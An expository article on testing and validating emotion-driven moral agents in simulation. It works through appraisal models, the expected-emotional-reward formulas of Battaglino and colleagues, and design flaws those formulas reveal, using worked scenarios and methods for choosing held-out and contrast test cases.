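# Validating emotion-driven moral agents in simulation: test scenarios, human judgement, run-time monitoring and debugging

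## What an emotion-driven moral agent is and what validating it means

An emotion-driven moral agent is a simulated agent whose choices between right and wrong depend on modelled emotions such as shame, guilt and pride. Researchers have designed such agents as characters for interactive stories, as members of simulated crowds and, in *An Emotional Agent for Moral Impairment Rehabilitation in TBI Patients*, as an aid for people with traumatic brain injury. Validating one, in the broad sense, means showing that it does what its designers intended, for the reasons they intended, and that this behaviour adequately reflects whatever the simulation represents.

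*Emotional Range in Value-sensitive Deliberation* (Battaglino, Damiano and Lesmo, 2013) gives the example of Max, who wants a chocolate sweet that belongs to Mary and can either steal it or ask for it. Stealing violates his value of honesty, so the program weighs the joy he can expect from eating the sweet against the shame he can expect from stealing it. Asking carries no shame, though Mary may say no. Max asks if he ranks honesty high enough, even when stealing is more likely to get him the sweet, but he steals if his craving is strong enough. The designers accept both outcomes because they wanted to simulate how people reason about values in practice, not to build an ideal moral reasoner.

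Verbs such as "feel" and "want" are shorthand here. In this model, an emotion is a record containing a type, an intensity, the goal or value that caused the emotion, and its target. Testers don't need to decide whether the program has experiences.

### Appraisal and the emotions it produces

The program produces these records by appraisal, the step in which the agent judges a situation against its goals and values. The idea comes from psychology, where appraisal theorists hold that people constantly evaluate how events bear on their concerns, and that different evaluations underlie different emotions. The same situation can be evaluated in several ways. *The Challenge of “Defining” Emotions* gives the example of somebody escaping a harm, which can give rise to relief if it is seen as an escape, or gratification if it is seen as confirming a prediction. Two people can therefore disagree about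 what Max would feel without either having misread the story, which complicates any test that uses human answers as its standard.

Many designers rely on the OCC model, named after Ortony, Clore and Collins, which comes from their book *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (2022, first published in 1988). As *Start Your EM(otion En)gine* (2023) summarises it, people judge events by their consequences for their goals, actions by their standards, and objects by their tastes. Moral agents mostly judge events and actions, using their values in place of standards. A value is "at stake" when an action or event violates or threatens it.

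| What the agent judges | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| An event, against its goals | Joy | Distress |
| Its own action, against its values | Pride | Shame (or self-reproach) |
| Another's action, against its values | Admiration | Reproach |
| An event and its own action together | Gratification | Remorse |
| An event and another's action together | Gratitude | Anger |

Pride, shame, admiration and reproach are moral emotions because they arise from judging an action against a value or norm. Guilt is also a moral emotion, though the table does not list it separately. The combined emotions need both kinds of judgement. For example, Max feels remorse if he steals the sweet and Mary then refuses to have dinner with him, because he has put honesty at stake and lost an evening he wanted.

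In *Social Emotions from the Perspective of the Computational Belief-Desire Theory of Emotion*, Reisenzein (2015) argues, against appraisal theory, that a belief and a desire are enough to produce an emotion. Max is happy if he wants the sweet and comes to believe that he has it; he doesn't also need to judge that having it is good for him. On this view, an agent that computes explicit variables such as "desirable" or "blameworthy" includes a step that people don't perform. A good match between the agent's joy and people's joy would not show which theory is right, because both predict joy in the same situations.

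### Beliefs, desires and intentions

A BDI agent has explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs are what it takes to be true (Mary has a sweet), its desires are what it would like to bring about (Max eats the sweet), and its intentions are the desires it has committed to. Battaglino and colleagues attach three sets of conditions to every goal, which determine when the agent adopts it, when it counts as achieved and when it counts as out of reach. They also add values, each with a rank, a number for how far society shares it, and a list of violation conditions. A value is at stake as soon as the agent believes that one of its violation conditions holds.

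The agent then runs through a cycle, first updating its beliefs, checking its values and adopting goals. When a value is at stake, it adopts a moral goal. If Max sees a robber attack an old lady for her necklace, for example, he adopts the goal of re-establishing honesty. For every goal, the program works out the available plans far enough to determine which goals and values each would serve or harm. It scores each plan by its expected emotional reward (anticipated joy and pride minus anticipated shame and distress) and adopts the plan with the best score as the intention. After Max acts, the program appraises the situation again based on the actual outcome, and the resulting emotions may differ from those it anticipated. For example, Max may expect joy when he asks Mary, but feel distress if her refusal puts the sweet out of reach.

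### Why designers use emotions at all

There are several reasons to give an agent such as Max moral emotions rather than just a rule against stealing. Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016), in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, object that fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics require a robot to understand the rules and their consequences fully, reason perfectly and perceive the situation accurately. They would rather have a robot learn right and wrong from its dealings with other agents. Emotions also supply a motive. Reisenzein suggests that the feeling a person has on vividly imagining a violation can prevent it. Battaglino and Damiano (2014), in *A Character Model with Moral Emotions*, take up Robert Frank's view that moral sentiments are commitment devices, which lead people to overcome selfish behaviour. Ferreira, Mascarenhas and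 colleagues, in *An Agent Model for the Appraisal of Normative Events*, argue that characters who react only to their own goals and preferences cannot show shame, and so are less believable where social norms matter. These reasons suit different products, since a story character has to convince an audience, while a robot that learns not to hurt people has to refrain from hurting them whether or not it is convincing.

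Most of the examples below use one of three designs. Value-based BDI agents such as Max deliberate over explicit plans and values. Reactive crowd agents, such as those in Headleand's Trilogy simulation, respond directly to their surroundings, and an emotion layer alters the response. In agents built on language models, appraisals result from training rather than from rules written by programmers.

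### Four questions about one agent

Saying that such an agent "works" can mean that its program follows its specification, that it matches how people feel and act, that observers find it lifelike, or that it behaves morally. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

Verification checks whether a program matches its specification. Suppose the model subtracts shame from a plan's score, but the programmer adds it. Max now steals partly because theft brings shame, so the program is wrong. Yet an onlooker sees a greedy boy take a sweet and hang his head, and notices nothing wrong.

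The check also depends on a consistent specification. In the paper by Battaglino and colleagues, the table of emotion rules produces remorse when the agent achieves a goal and puts a value at stake, but the text says the goal must fail. Max would feel remorse as he eats the stolen sweet according to the table, but only once Mary refuses dinner according to the text. The designers probably meant what the text says, because the table computes the strength of remorse from self-reproach and distress, and distress arises only when a goal fails. If so, an agent programmed with the table's condition would pass verification against the table but not behave as the designers intended.

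A program without errors can still misrepresent people. In the narrow sense used by simulation researchers, validation checks whether the specified behaviour adequately represents what is being simulated. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a review of social simulations that use language models, adds that the match should extend to the underlying mechanisms and hold across the situations the model is intended for. If Max asks for the sweet and Mary gives it to him, the program registers only joy, because in this model pride arises only when an action restores a value that was already at stake. Many people would expect him to be a little proud of having resisted temptation. Battaglino and Damiano found this gap when they compared their model with people's expectations. Some participants attributed pride to a character for having preserved a value,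 where the model generated none, and the designers thought this answer reasonable. So Max can follow his specification exactly, choose the act that people would choose, and still have the wrong emotions.

Face validity is the judgement that a simulation looks right to someone who inspects it, and believability is how lifelike observers find the behaviour, whether or not it is accurate or right. Researchers rely heavily on such judgements. Of the 35 papers covered in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, 15 relied on subjective validation alone and 22 had no other primary technique. In the worst cases, researchers asked a language model to rate its own believability. Human ratings of believability may be nearly the right measure for a story character, since its designers want it to seem lifelike, but they are a poor measure for a simulation used to find out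 what people would do.

Ferreira and colleagues showed each of 301 participants one version of a scene in which a character lights a cigarette in a bar with a no-smoking sign. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how much shame and anger another character felt and how much of each they felt themselves. The two sets of ratings correlated, which the researchers took as a sign that the model generates emotions similar to those people feel in such situations. But the participants had just watched the character react. They may have based their ratings of themselves on that reaction, or projected their own feelings onto the character, so the correlation is better evidence of how they understood the character than of how people feel in such situations.

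Whether Max acts rightly is a separate question. A Max who steals a sweet when his craving is strong and is ashamed afterwards may be an accurate and lifelike portrait of a child, but he has still stolen. If he never touched another person's property, whatever the temptation, his conduct would be faultless but he would resemble few children. Battaglino and Damiano acknowledge this limit. They label the action that the model chose as "right" when reporting their experiment, but add that "no choice can be defined as right or wrong", since scales of values are subjective. This position is defensible for designers of fictional characters, but anyone who wants to claim that an agent acts well must argue for a moral standard from outside the model.

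### The gap between act and motive

Suppose the program runs and Max asks for the sweet. Anticipated shame at stealing it may have decided his choice. Or he may care nothing for honesty and ask only because he expects to lose his dinner with Mary if he steals. Or a typing error in the conditions for the stealing action may keep the planner from ever finding that plan, which leaves asking as the only option. The same act can come from a moral emotion, self-interest or a programming error, and watching Max ask another hundred times will not show which one caused it.

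In Reisenzein's example, Maria has lied to her friend Berta and wishes she had not. She feels regret if she wishes this only because the lie has landed her in trouble, and guilt if she wishes it because she broke a rule that she wants to keep for reasons other than her own advantage. Her belief (that she lied) and her immediate desire (not to have lied) are the same in both cases, but in guilt that desire derives from a desire to comply with a norm, which must not itself rest on a hope of reputation or a fear of sanctions. Reisenzein bases the distinction on his own intuitions about imagined cases, so it remains a proposal about what guilt is. Even so, it implies that testers who want to establish that Max had a moral motive need a record of where the desire not to steal came from, as well as of the desire itself.

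Designers also differ on where to draw the line between moral emotion and prudence. Balkenius and colleagues treat shame as the expectation of social punishment, such as contempt or ridicule, and pride as the expectation of admiration or praise. By Reisenzein's standard, an agent that refrains from theft only because it fears contempt is acting out of self-interest. The model behind Max falls between these positions, because the strength of his shame depends both on how highly he ranks honesty and on how far society shares that value, which Battaglino and colleagues take as a measure of the reproach he will receive from others. Whether Max acts from a moral emotion or from prudence is therefore partly a matter of definition, and the designers have to supply that definition before anyone can test for the difference.

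The same gap appears when one simulated agent judges another. Battaglino and colleagues base blame on an action's effects, whatever the motive, but they define an action as praiseworthy only if the agent performing it has the goal of restoring a value. Their rule for generating admiration, however, checks only that another agent's action has restored the value. The rule would therefore make the old lady admire a passer-by who tripped the robber by accident, even though the definition would not count the action as praiseworthy.

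The same difficulty arises with language models. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026) lists the "facsimile problem" as one obstacle, meaning that a model may imitate reasoning without genuine understanding. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) describes the risk for simulation, which may fail when conditions change if researchers have mistaken plausible behaviour for a faithful mechanism. Changing the conditions can also serve as a partial test. If the sweet is put where Mary will never learn who took it, the Max who feared for his dinner now steals it. The Max who is ashamed of theft still asks, provided that his shame does not depend on being found out. The Max with the typing error also still asks, so a tester has to look inside the program to tell him from the honest one.

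## Writing down the intended behaviour so that a test can fail

Inspecting Max's program helps only if the tester knows what they should find there, and "the agent should act morally" is too vague to settle that. Someone could call anything Max does with Mary's sweet moral, or at least a lifelike lapse, so no result counts against the claim. A checkable claim specifies the starting conditions (the agent's values, goals and available plans), something the tester can observe, such as the chosen plan or the recorded emotion, and which results count as failure. The agent of Battaglino and colleagues is suitable for this kind of test because its choices follow from a few published formulas, so a tester can work out on paper what the program should do and compare that with what it does.

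### The formulas for expected emotional reward

For every plan, written π, the agent computes four anticipated emotions.

| Anticipated emotion | Formula | What the sum covers |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | P(π) × Σ I(g) ÷ E(π) | Goals that the plan achieves |
| Distress | P(π) × Σ I(g) ÷ E(π) | Goals that the plan puts out of reach |
| Pride | P(π) × Σ [r(v) + d(v)] ÷ E(π) | Values at stake that the plan restores |
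| Shame | P(π) × Σ [r(v) + d(v)] ÷ E(π) | Values that the plan violates |

The sign Σ means "add up". P(π) is the probability that the plan reaches its goal, and E(π) is the plan's cost, which in the simplest case is the number of actions in it. I(g) is the importance of the goal g to the agent. For a value v, r(v) is its priority on the agent's own scale and d(v) is the degree to which society shares it. The agent chooses between plans by the total:

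Expected emotional reward = (joy + pride) − (distress + shame)

A specification has to identify which version of the formulas it uses, because they changed between publications. In the 2013 paper, r and d each run from −1 to 1. In their 2014 evaluation, Battaglino and Damiano distinguish the importance of achieving a goal from the importance of failing at it, and they use priorities such as 7.0 and 8.5, far outside that range. The likely explanation is the version of the model that the designers built into FAtiMA, an existing software architecture for emotional characters. That version, described in *Telling the Difference Between Asking and Stealing* (Battaglino, Damiano and Dias, 2014), drops d and puts priorities on a scale from 0 to 10.

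The range affects behaviour because, on the 2013 scale, an agent can gain by violating a value that it holds. Suppose the agent gives the value a priority of 0.3 in a society that rejects it, so that d is −0.5. The sum is −0.2, so the anticipated "shame" is negative, and subtracting it raises the plan's score. This can't happen if priorities run from 0 to 10 and d is left out.

### The Wallace scenario

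Wallace and Charlie are cousins. Their uncle George grows prize roses in a nursery that he wants nobody to enter. Charlie wants a rose for his girlfriend and asks Wallace, who knows where the nursery key is, to give him the key. Giving Charlie the key deceives George and violates Honesty, which has a priority of 7.0 for Wallace. Refusing violates Loyalty to Charlie, which has a priority of 8.5.

No goal is in play and neither plan restores a value, so joy, distress and pride are all zero. Battaglino and Damiano assume that each plan consists of one action and cannot fail. They give no figures for d, and leaving it out gives

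- giving the key: 0 − (1 × 7.0 ÷ 1) = −7.0
- refusing: 0 − (1 × 8.5 ÷ 1) = −8.5

Since −7.0 is the higher score, Wallace gives Charlie the key and is ashamed of having put honesty at stake.

This already works as a test, which fails if Wallace refuses, gives the key without shame, or feels shame about loyalty. It would catch the error of adding shame where the model subtracts it, because refusing would then score 8.5 and be chosen. But a program containing only the instruction "give the key and record shame about honesty" would pass.

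A worked case also needs one consistent set of numbers. In another of the 2014 scenarios, Mark must choose between staying in New York to become a judge and moving to Italy with his wife and child. The text gives the value Family a priority of 8.0, but the accompanying figure gives it 7.0, and they also give different numbers for how much Mark wants to be a judge. If failing at a goal matters as much as achieving it, staying scores −7.5 with the numbers in the text and −7.0 with those in the figure. Mark stays in New York either way, but a test that compared scores would fail a correct program if the program used one set of numbers and the test used the other.

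### Properties that hold across many cases

To rule out a program that merely recites the right answer, a designer can state properties, meaning claims about a whole range of settings.

Almost any designer would want raising the priority of honesty never to make deception more likely. The formulas have this property because raising the priority can only lower the score of a plan that violates honesty, and can never lower the score of a plan that doesn't. To check the program, the tester reruns the Wallace scenario with honesty set at every level from 0 to 10 and everything else fixed. If Wallace refuses the key at one level but not at every higher one, the fault is in the program rather than the formulas.

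The formulas also predict where his choice changes. With loyalty at 8.5, Wallace should give the key when honesty is at 8.4 and refuse when it is at 8.6. The specification has a gap at exactly 8.5, where the two plans tie. The algorithm in the 2013 paper replaces its current best plan only when it finds a strictly better one, so Wallace keeps whichever plan the program examined first. Battaglino and Damiano describe a character with two equal rewards as facing a dilemma, so they almost certainly did not intend the order of a list to resolve it.

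The switch does not always come where two priorities cross. Max's choice between stealing and asking pits a value against a craving. If both plans cost the same, he steals when

r(honesty) < I(sweet) × (1 − P(asking) ÷ P(stealing))

Suppose stealing always works, asking works half the time and the sweet has an importance of 8. Max then steals if honesty has a priority below 4. If he craves the sweet more, at 10, this limit rises to 5. But if asking is as likely to work as stealing, the limit is zero, and Max will ask if he values honesty at all, however much he craves the sweet. So the designers' remark that a strong enough desire can lead Max to steal holds only when stealing is more likely to work than asking, is easier, or is the only way to get the sweet. A tester who did not work out the limit might report Max's restraint as a bug.

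The claim that a violated value always produces shame is imprecise, because the agent registers shame only when its own action adds a violation condition to its beliefs. If the designer writes the condition as "George has been deceived", Wallace's first lie adds it and makes him ashamed. His second lie produces no new shame because the condition already holds. The agent also feels no shame over a violation if it does not know that its own action caused it. A precise version would read: whenever the agent comes to believe that one of its actions has violated a value, it records shame with an intensity above zero, and it does so for each violating action. The 2013 rules record shame for each violating action only if the designer writes a separate condition for each lie.

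Because the formulas add everything up, they have other properties that not every designer will want. Tom, the third character in the 2014 scenarios, can humiliate a classmate, Pier, who spread lies about him and took his post as director of the school newspaper. Revenge violates Pity (7.5), restores Justice (8.5) and achieves Tom's goal of being director again. Letting the matter go has no effects and scores zero. Revenge scores 1.0 plus the importance of the goal, so Tom takes it. If the goal has an importance of 5, Pity would need a priority above 13.5 to stop him, and the scale ends at 10. No value works as a veto in this model, since enough joy and pride can outweigh any of them. Several lesser values can also outweigh a greater one. If giving Charlie the key also violated a value with a priority of 2, the total against it would be 9.0, and Wallace would refuse. A program that protected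 only the agent's highest value would agree with the formulas in the original Wallace scenario but not in this variant, so a designer who cares about the difference has to include a test case like it.

All these properties assume that priorities stay fixed during a run. In *Coping with Moral Emotions*, Battaglino and Damiano (2015) propose an extension in which priorities can change. An agent that feels shame lowers the priority of the value it has violated, which weakens the emotion, and carries on with its plan. After giving Charlie the key, Wallace would rank honesty below 7.0 and deceive George more readily the next time. Unless something limits the reduction, honesty could fall to zero, and violating it would then cause no shame at all. Remorse instead gives the agent the goal of restoring both the value and the failed goal. Wallace would therefore try to make amends if the deception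 made one of his goals fail, and would care less about honesty if it didn't. Some people may behave this way, but a designer who intends it should write it down, and a tester should record the priorities at the moment of each decision, or the falling priority will look like a bug.

### When a longer plan carries less shame

In the Wallace scenario, every plan has a cost (E) of 1 and a success probability (P) of 1, so multiplying by P and dividing by E does not change the score. Other values reveal a defect. The figures that follow are calculated from the published formulas, not taken from a run of the program. Giving the key is still a single action that always succeeds, and it scores −7.0.

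| How Wallace would refuse | Score for refusing | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| One step, certain to succeed | −8.5 | Gives the key |
| One step, succeeds 9 times in 10 | −7.65 | Gives the key |
| One step, succeeds 8 times in 10 | −6.8 | Refuses |
| One step, succeeds half the time | −4.25 | Refuses |
| Two steps, certain to succeed | −4.25 | Refuses |

Wallace's values and the disloyalty to Charlie are the same in every row. He changes his mind because he has to walk across the garden before saying no, or because Charlie might persuade him otherwise. The choice changes when the probability of success divided by the cost falls below 7.0 ÷ 8.5, or about 0.82.

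Combining the four formulas makes the cause easier to see. All four contain the factor P(π) ÷ E(π), so the expected emotional reward is that factor multiplied by a sum: the goals achieved and values restored, minus the goals lost and values violated. When the sum is positive, the agent prefers plans that take little effort and are likely to work, as it should. When the sum is negative, a smaller factor brings the score closer to zero, so the agent prefers plans that take more effort and are likely to fail. Wallace could improve his score for giving the key from −7.0 to −0.7 by adding nine pointless steps. The formulas do not penalise this, although a planner that looks for short plans may never propose it.

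The published tests could not have revealed this. Battaglino and Damiano fixed cost and probability at 1 for simplicity when they compared the model with participants' expectations, and left evaluating them to a later experiment. The FAtiMA demonstration did vary the probability of success. Two hungry characters, Boo and Charlie, could steal a sweet or ask for it, and asking was less likely to work. But asking violated no value, so there was no shame for the formula to discount in the less likely plan. To expose the defect, a test needs a plan that violates a value and is also long or uncertain. It must also check a property that the defect would break, for instance that adding a step with no effect on any goal or value never improves a plan's score. The check on raising the priority of honesty would miss the problem, because the formulas pass it whatever the cost and probability.

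### Flaw or defensible discount

It makes sense to discount anticipated shame somewhat for probability. If the drawer may be locked, Max may fail to steal the sweet, so he can reasonably expect less shame. The designers based their treatment of intensity on an expected-utility model, which weights each outcome by its likelihood. They took it from work by Gratch and colleagues, whose *Assessing the validity of appraisal-based models of emotion* (2009) compared how accurately competing models predicted people's emotional responses and found clear differences. Researchers can therefore measure how strongly people discount anticipated shame.

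P(π) is the wrong probability for calculating shame. It is the chance that the plan reaches its goal, but shame depends on the chance that the plan violates a value. A plan can violate a value even if it fails to reach its goal. For example, if Wallace refuses and Charlie then finds the key himself, the refusal has failed to protect the roses, but Wallace has still let his cousin down, so his shame should not shrink.

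If "failing" means that Wallace loses his nerve before he can say no, he has not been disloyal, but presumably he hands over the key instead, which violates honesty. If this happens half the time, the expected score for trying to refuse is halfway between −8.5 and −7.0, or −7.75, which is worse than the −7.0 for simply giving Charlie the key. No other probability would make trying to refuse the better choice, because a mixture of two options cannot beat the better of them. The discount in the published formula gives −4.25 because it treats a failed refusal as having no moral consequences.

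Dividing shame by cost is harder to defend. It implies that people expect to feel less ashamed the more trouble they take to wrong somebody, but premeditation usually makes a wrong look worse. It also makes the agent's morals depend on how finely the author has described a plan. Rewriting "refuse" as "find Charlie, then refuse" turns one action into two and halves the shame. This matters in practice because the agent expands its plans only partly while deliberating.

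The papers suggest that the designers did not settle on this treatment of cost. The 2013 paper describes cost as reducing the intensity of goal-based emotions and does not mention moral ones, but its rules for the emotions an agent feels after acting multiply self-reproach by effort. If the importance of any moral goal is left out, as it is in the paper's prose, a Wallace who refuses in two steps would therefore anticipate shame of 4.25 and then feel shame of 17. The 2014 evaluation states that value-related emotions derive from the importance of values and mentions effort only for goal-related ones. The OCC model, the psychological theory behind the agent model, makes a similar distinction. As *Teachable Agent* (2015) summarises it, likelihood and effort affect emotions about prospects, such as anticipated events, while emotions about actions depend on how praiseworthy the action is, how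 far it departs from expected norms and how closely one identifies with whoever performed it. Anticipated shame is an emotion about an action that is also a prospect, so the theory leaves some room for likelihood to affect it, but the role of effort is less clear.

Discounting by the probability of a violation is defensible, but the formula as printed is flawed because it uses the probability of success and divides by cost. The designer could instead weight each value by the probability that the plan violates it. The planner should be able to estimate this probability, since its actions already list their possible effects with probabilities. The program could subtract cost separately from every plan's score. A two-step refusal would then score slightly worse than a one-step refusal, and Wallace would give Charlie the key in both cases. Evidence that people feel less shame about wrongs that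 take more effort could still justify the original formula as a model of people, but the designers would have to collect that evidence first.

### Who decides what is intended

So far, the intended behaviour has come from the designers, which is often sufficient for a fictional character. A story editor based Wallace on Ophelia in *Hamlet*, who must either lie to Hamlet or be disloyal to her father, and checked that the model's output was consistent with the original story. For other scenarios in *Narrative Scenarios as a Testbed for Moral Agents*, Battaglino and Damiano (2014) worked with a drama expert to choose scenes from works such as *Hamlet* and *The Count of Monte Cristo* for which literary critics had established what the characters feel. A member of a simulated crowd has no author or critics, so its designers need another source for the intended behaviour.

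Moral theory can supply the intended behaviour, but its requirements may not fit the model. Someone who thinks deception is always wrong would require Wallace to refuse the key no matter how highly he ranks loyalty, and a model without vetoes cannot guarantee this. Someone who judges actions by their consequences would want the choice to depend on what happens to George and Charlie, but the formulas count only Wallace's own anticipated emotions, so George's loss matters only as far as Wallace has a goal or value that concerns it.

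The remaining option is to ask the people whom the agent represents or affects. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for this. It is designed for robots and other AI agents rather than emotional characters, but the problem of turning a principle into a testable requirement is the same. Ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users start from principles such as autonomy and find something observable that can stand in for each, such as a person's assent. They then write rules with a trigger, a response, a time limit and any exceptions.

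Calinescu and colleagues' main example is a care robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. One rule requires it to call emergency support within four minutes of finding a person on the floor, but forbids the call if the person does not assent. This exception protects the person's autonomy, but an unconscious person cannot assent, so the rule forbids the call when it is most needed. Calinescu and colleagues revise the exception to apply only if the person is responsive, so the robot also needs a way to check responsiveness. When they later describe the safeguard that enforces the revised rule, they omit the new condition, and the call is again blocked unless the person assents. This is probably loose wording, but a programmer who worked from that sentence would reintroduce the fault. Asking the right people therefore does not guarantee that the written rule captures what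 they meant. The rule also needs testing, partly by automatic checking, against cases that the people who wrote it did not have in mind.

People may also disagree about what they want. Calinescu and colleagues accept that a project may have to be cancelled if the stakeholders cannot agree on its requirements, which is sensible for a robot that will enter somebody's home. The designers of a simulated population can instead represent the disagreement by giving agents different priorities.

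Besides setting priorities, someone has to decide which values an action upholds or violates. Wallace faces a conflict because a designer classed handing over the key as a violation of honesty. Others might see it as generosity towards Charlie, or think that George is being unreasonable about his roses, and adjusting the priorities would not express their view. To address this, Battaglino and Damiano suggest an experiment in which participants see what a character does and say which value they associate with the action.

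## Choosing the test scenarios

Designers can work out what an agent should do from its values, goals and plans, but they still have to choose which situations to test. A scenario only tests an agent if a faulty version would behave differently in it. In one story, Tom can humiliate the classmate who spread lies about him and took his post running the school newspaper. This is a weak test because Tom takes revenge whether he cares about justice or only wants his post back.

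### Where test cases come from

Scenes from fiction come with an interpretation written by people outside the project. In the selection by Battaglino and Damiano, Hamlet is angry with Ophelia because her lie violates honesty and threatens his goal of saving her from the corruption of the court. A tester can therefore check the cause of the emotion as well as its name. But people who know the play may answer from memory, so for another experiment Battaglino and Damiano disguised their sources and gave Ophelia's dilemma to a character called Wallace. Fiction also favours extreme conflicts. The scenarios of Tom and Mark come from a nineteenth-century catalogue of thirty-six dramatic situations. In the stories of Wallace, Tom and Mark, the action that the model chooses always brings shame, so a program that recorded shame after every action would also get that emotion right.

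Everyday cases with an obvious answer catch that fault. If Max eats his own sweet, he should feel joy and no shame. If Mary is handing out sweets to anyone who asks, he should ask. Hardly anyone would dispute these answers, so a failed test almost certainly means the agent is faulty. Passing proves little, though, because a very crude program would pass too.

Philosophical dilemmas have the opposite problem. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one person. The case is easy to encode and shows which principle the agent puts first, but people disagree about the right answer. Schicktanz, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI-Assisted Ethics*, report that critics find such thought experiments too narrow or abstract. They add that the experiments' empirical validity is often low and that the prejudices of ethicists or developers can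 bias the reasoning. They propose simulating concrete settings, such as dementia care, using data on how people behave and interviews about what they value. The trolley problem also doesn't test the weakness of an emotion-driven agent like Max, which is his craving, because whoever diverts the trolley usually gains nothing by it and so isn't tempted.

People in recorded real events faced temptation and had something to lose. But a record of an evacuation may show that a man ran past somebody who had fallen, and not show what he felt or how he ranked his values. A designer can always reproduce his behaviour by giving the simulated man a low priority for helping others, so the record tests the agent only if the priorities come from a source other than the record.

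Schaat (2016), in *Simulation of Foundational Human Information-Processing in Social Context*, took the test scenarios from a survey about switching to renewable electricity. The questions corresponded to parameters of the model, such as the respondent's attitude to green electricity, norms, current mood and trust in gut feelings. Schaat configured simulated agents to match clusters of respondents and gave them a message from a friend who had switched. The agents' inclination to switch broadly matched the survey without further adjustment, although at least two of the eleven clusters fitted poorly. This is better evidence than a match obtained by tuning, but the test was easy to pass because attitude to green electricity was one of the inputs, and an agent that starts out liking green electricity will tend to choose it in almost any model.

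A program can also generate cases systematically, an approach usually called model-based testing. *Model-Based Testing, Using Belief-Desire-Intentions Agents, of Control Code for Robots* (2016) applies it to a task in which a person asks a robot for table legs. A controlling program gives a simulated person different beliefs, for example about which leg to request or whether they have become bored, and each run produces a test sequence. The researchers still chose by hand which beliefs to vary. *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (2016) compares this technique with deriving tests from automata, which are formal models of every state a system can be in. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents were easier to program and avoided the rapid growth in the number of states. However, because the method computes its tests in advance, it suits environments whose model does not change.

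The same technique could generate scenarios in which Tom believes that Pier has apologised, or that a teacher is watching. Nobody has written down what Tom should do in these cases, so the tester has to rely on general properties, such as the rule that giving honesty a higher priority never makes deception more likely.

### Can a case that shaped the design also test it?

Schaat's thesis belongs to the SiMA project, which builds simulated people from psychoanalytic and neuroscientific theories. The project's method starts from example cases. In the main case, two agents face a single schnitzel, and a hungry agent can eat it, share it, give it away, beat the other agent or leave. The team first writes the case as a story that explains why the agents behave as they do. It then turns the story into a structured description of the starting conditions (personality, memories, surroundings and internal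 state), the mental process they trigger and the action that should follow. For alternative scenarios, the team changes some of the conditions and predicts how the action will change. Programmers then write general functions that can produce all of these processes, and run the same scenarios to see whether the agents behave as described.

Several of the scenarios involve moral emotions. In one, the agent has angry memories of its rival, but its strict norms forbid aggression. A defence mechanism turns some of the anger into guilt, which activates memories of sharing, and the agent shares. In another, the agent beats its rival if it associates blushing with anger, and shares if it associates blushing with joy.

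When a simulation does not match the description, the team looks for the cause in a fixed order. It first considers adjusting technical parameters, then reviews the starting conditions with psychoanalysts, then checks the model, and questions the underlying theories only if everything else fails. If a scenario passes after this process, the team has shown that some settings produce the behaviour. This is useful to know because many psychological theories are too vague or inconsistent to program. The scenarios also remain useful for checking that later changes have not broken anything. But they can't show that the model predicts behaviour, because the team adjusted it until it fitted them. Schaat recognises this danger and recommends testing against previously unknown data unless researchers have little freedom to vary the parameters.

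Schaat also ran a trial that followed that advice more closely. Psychoanalysts predicted, without seeing the results, how an agent's behaviour would change as the team varied one condition at a time. The team ran the simulations without seeing the predictions.

| Condition varied | Psychoanalysts' prediction | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to reflect, from low to high | Shares at a low level | Shares at a very high level |
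| Strictness of norms, from high to low | Shares at a medium-high to high level | Gives the food away at a low level |
| Other agent's expression, from angry to neutral | Eats when the anger is low | No change |
| Memory of the other agent, from negative to positive | Beats the other agent at a low positive level | Eats at a very low negative level |

None of the four results fully matches its prediction. Schaat counts the first as a success, presumably because sharing did appear, and describes the second as slightly different, although the generous act came at the opposite end of the scale. The second mismatch came from translating words such as "low" into numbers, the third exposed a gap in the model, and Schaat attributes the fourth to a faulty configuration. The scenarios that had driven the design had not revealed these problems.

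A held-out scenario is a test situation that played no part in building or tuning the agent. Ideally, somebody other than the programmers writes the situation and the expected answer, and keeps them sealed until the program is finished. If the agent fails and the programmers repair it, the scenario has influenced the design, so any later claim of success needs a new one. A held-out scenario should also differ from those used in development in more than its numbers. The psychoanalysts' predictions concerned new settings of the same scene, so even four perfect matches would not have shown how the agents behave in a dispute over money. Headleand tuned and tested the Trilogy crowd in one setting, so that test does not show how the crowd would behave in a different one.

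### Changing one thing about Tom

A few changes can make Tom's story a much better test. Revenge restores Justice (8.5) but violates Pity (7.5), so it scores 1.0 plus the importance of the post, for which Battaglino and Damiano give no figure. If that importance is again 5, revenge scores 6 and letting the matter go scores zero.

A contrast pair consists of two scenarios that differ in only one morally relevant feature. The obvious feature to remove is the post, but the tester has to remove it without changing what Pier did, because if Pier had never taken the post, the wrong to Tom would be smaller. For example, the school could close the newspaper before Tom opens Pier's backpack. Pier's offence is then the same, but revenge can't restore the post.

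Tom should still take revenge, because justice outweighs pity by 1.0. Raising Pity to 9.0 makes pity outweigh justice, and then only the post can change his choice. The table compares the published model with three faulty programs. The first uses only the post, the second uses only values, and the third always takes revenge.

| Variant | Model's score for revenge | Model | Counts only the post | Counts only values | Always takes revenge |
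|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +6.0 | Revenge | Revenge | Revenge | Revenge |
| No post | +1.0 | Revenge | Lets it go | Revenge | Revenge |
| Pity 9.0, no post | −0.5 | Lets it go | Lets it go | Lets it go | Revenge |
| Pity 9.0, with post | +4.5 | Revenge | Revenge | Lets it go | Revenge |

All four programs produce the same choice in the original story. Removing the post exposes the purely selfish Tom. Raising Pity as well exposes the Tom who always takes revenge, and then restoring the post exposes the Tom who counts only values. In this last variant, Tom cares more about pity than justice, but he still humiliates Pier for a job on a school newspaper because the model has no vetoes. Any post with an importance above 0.5 would lead to the same choice.

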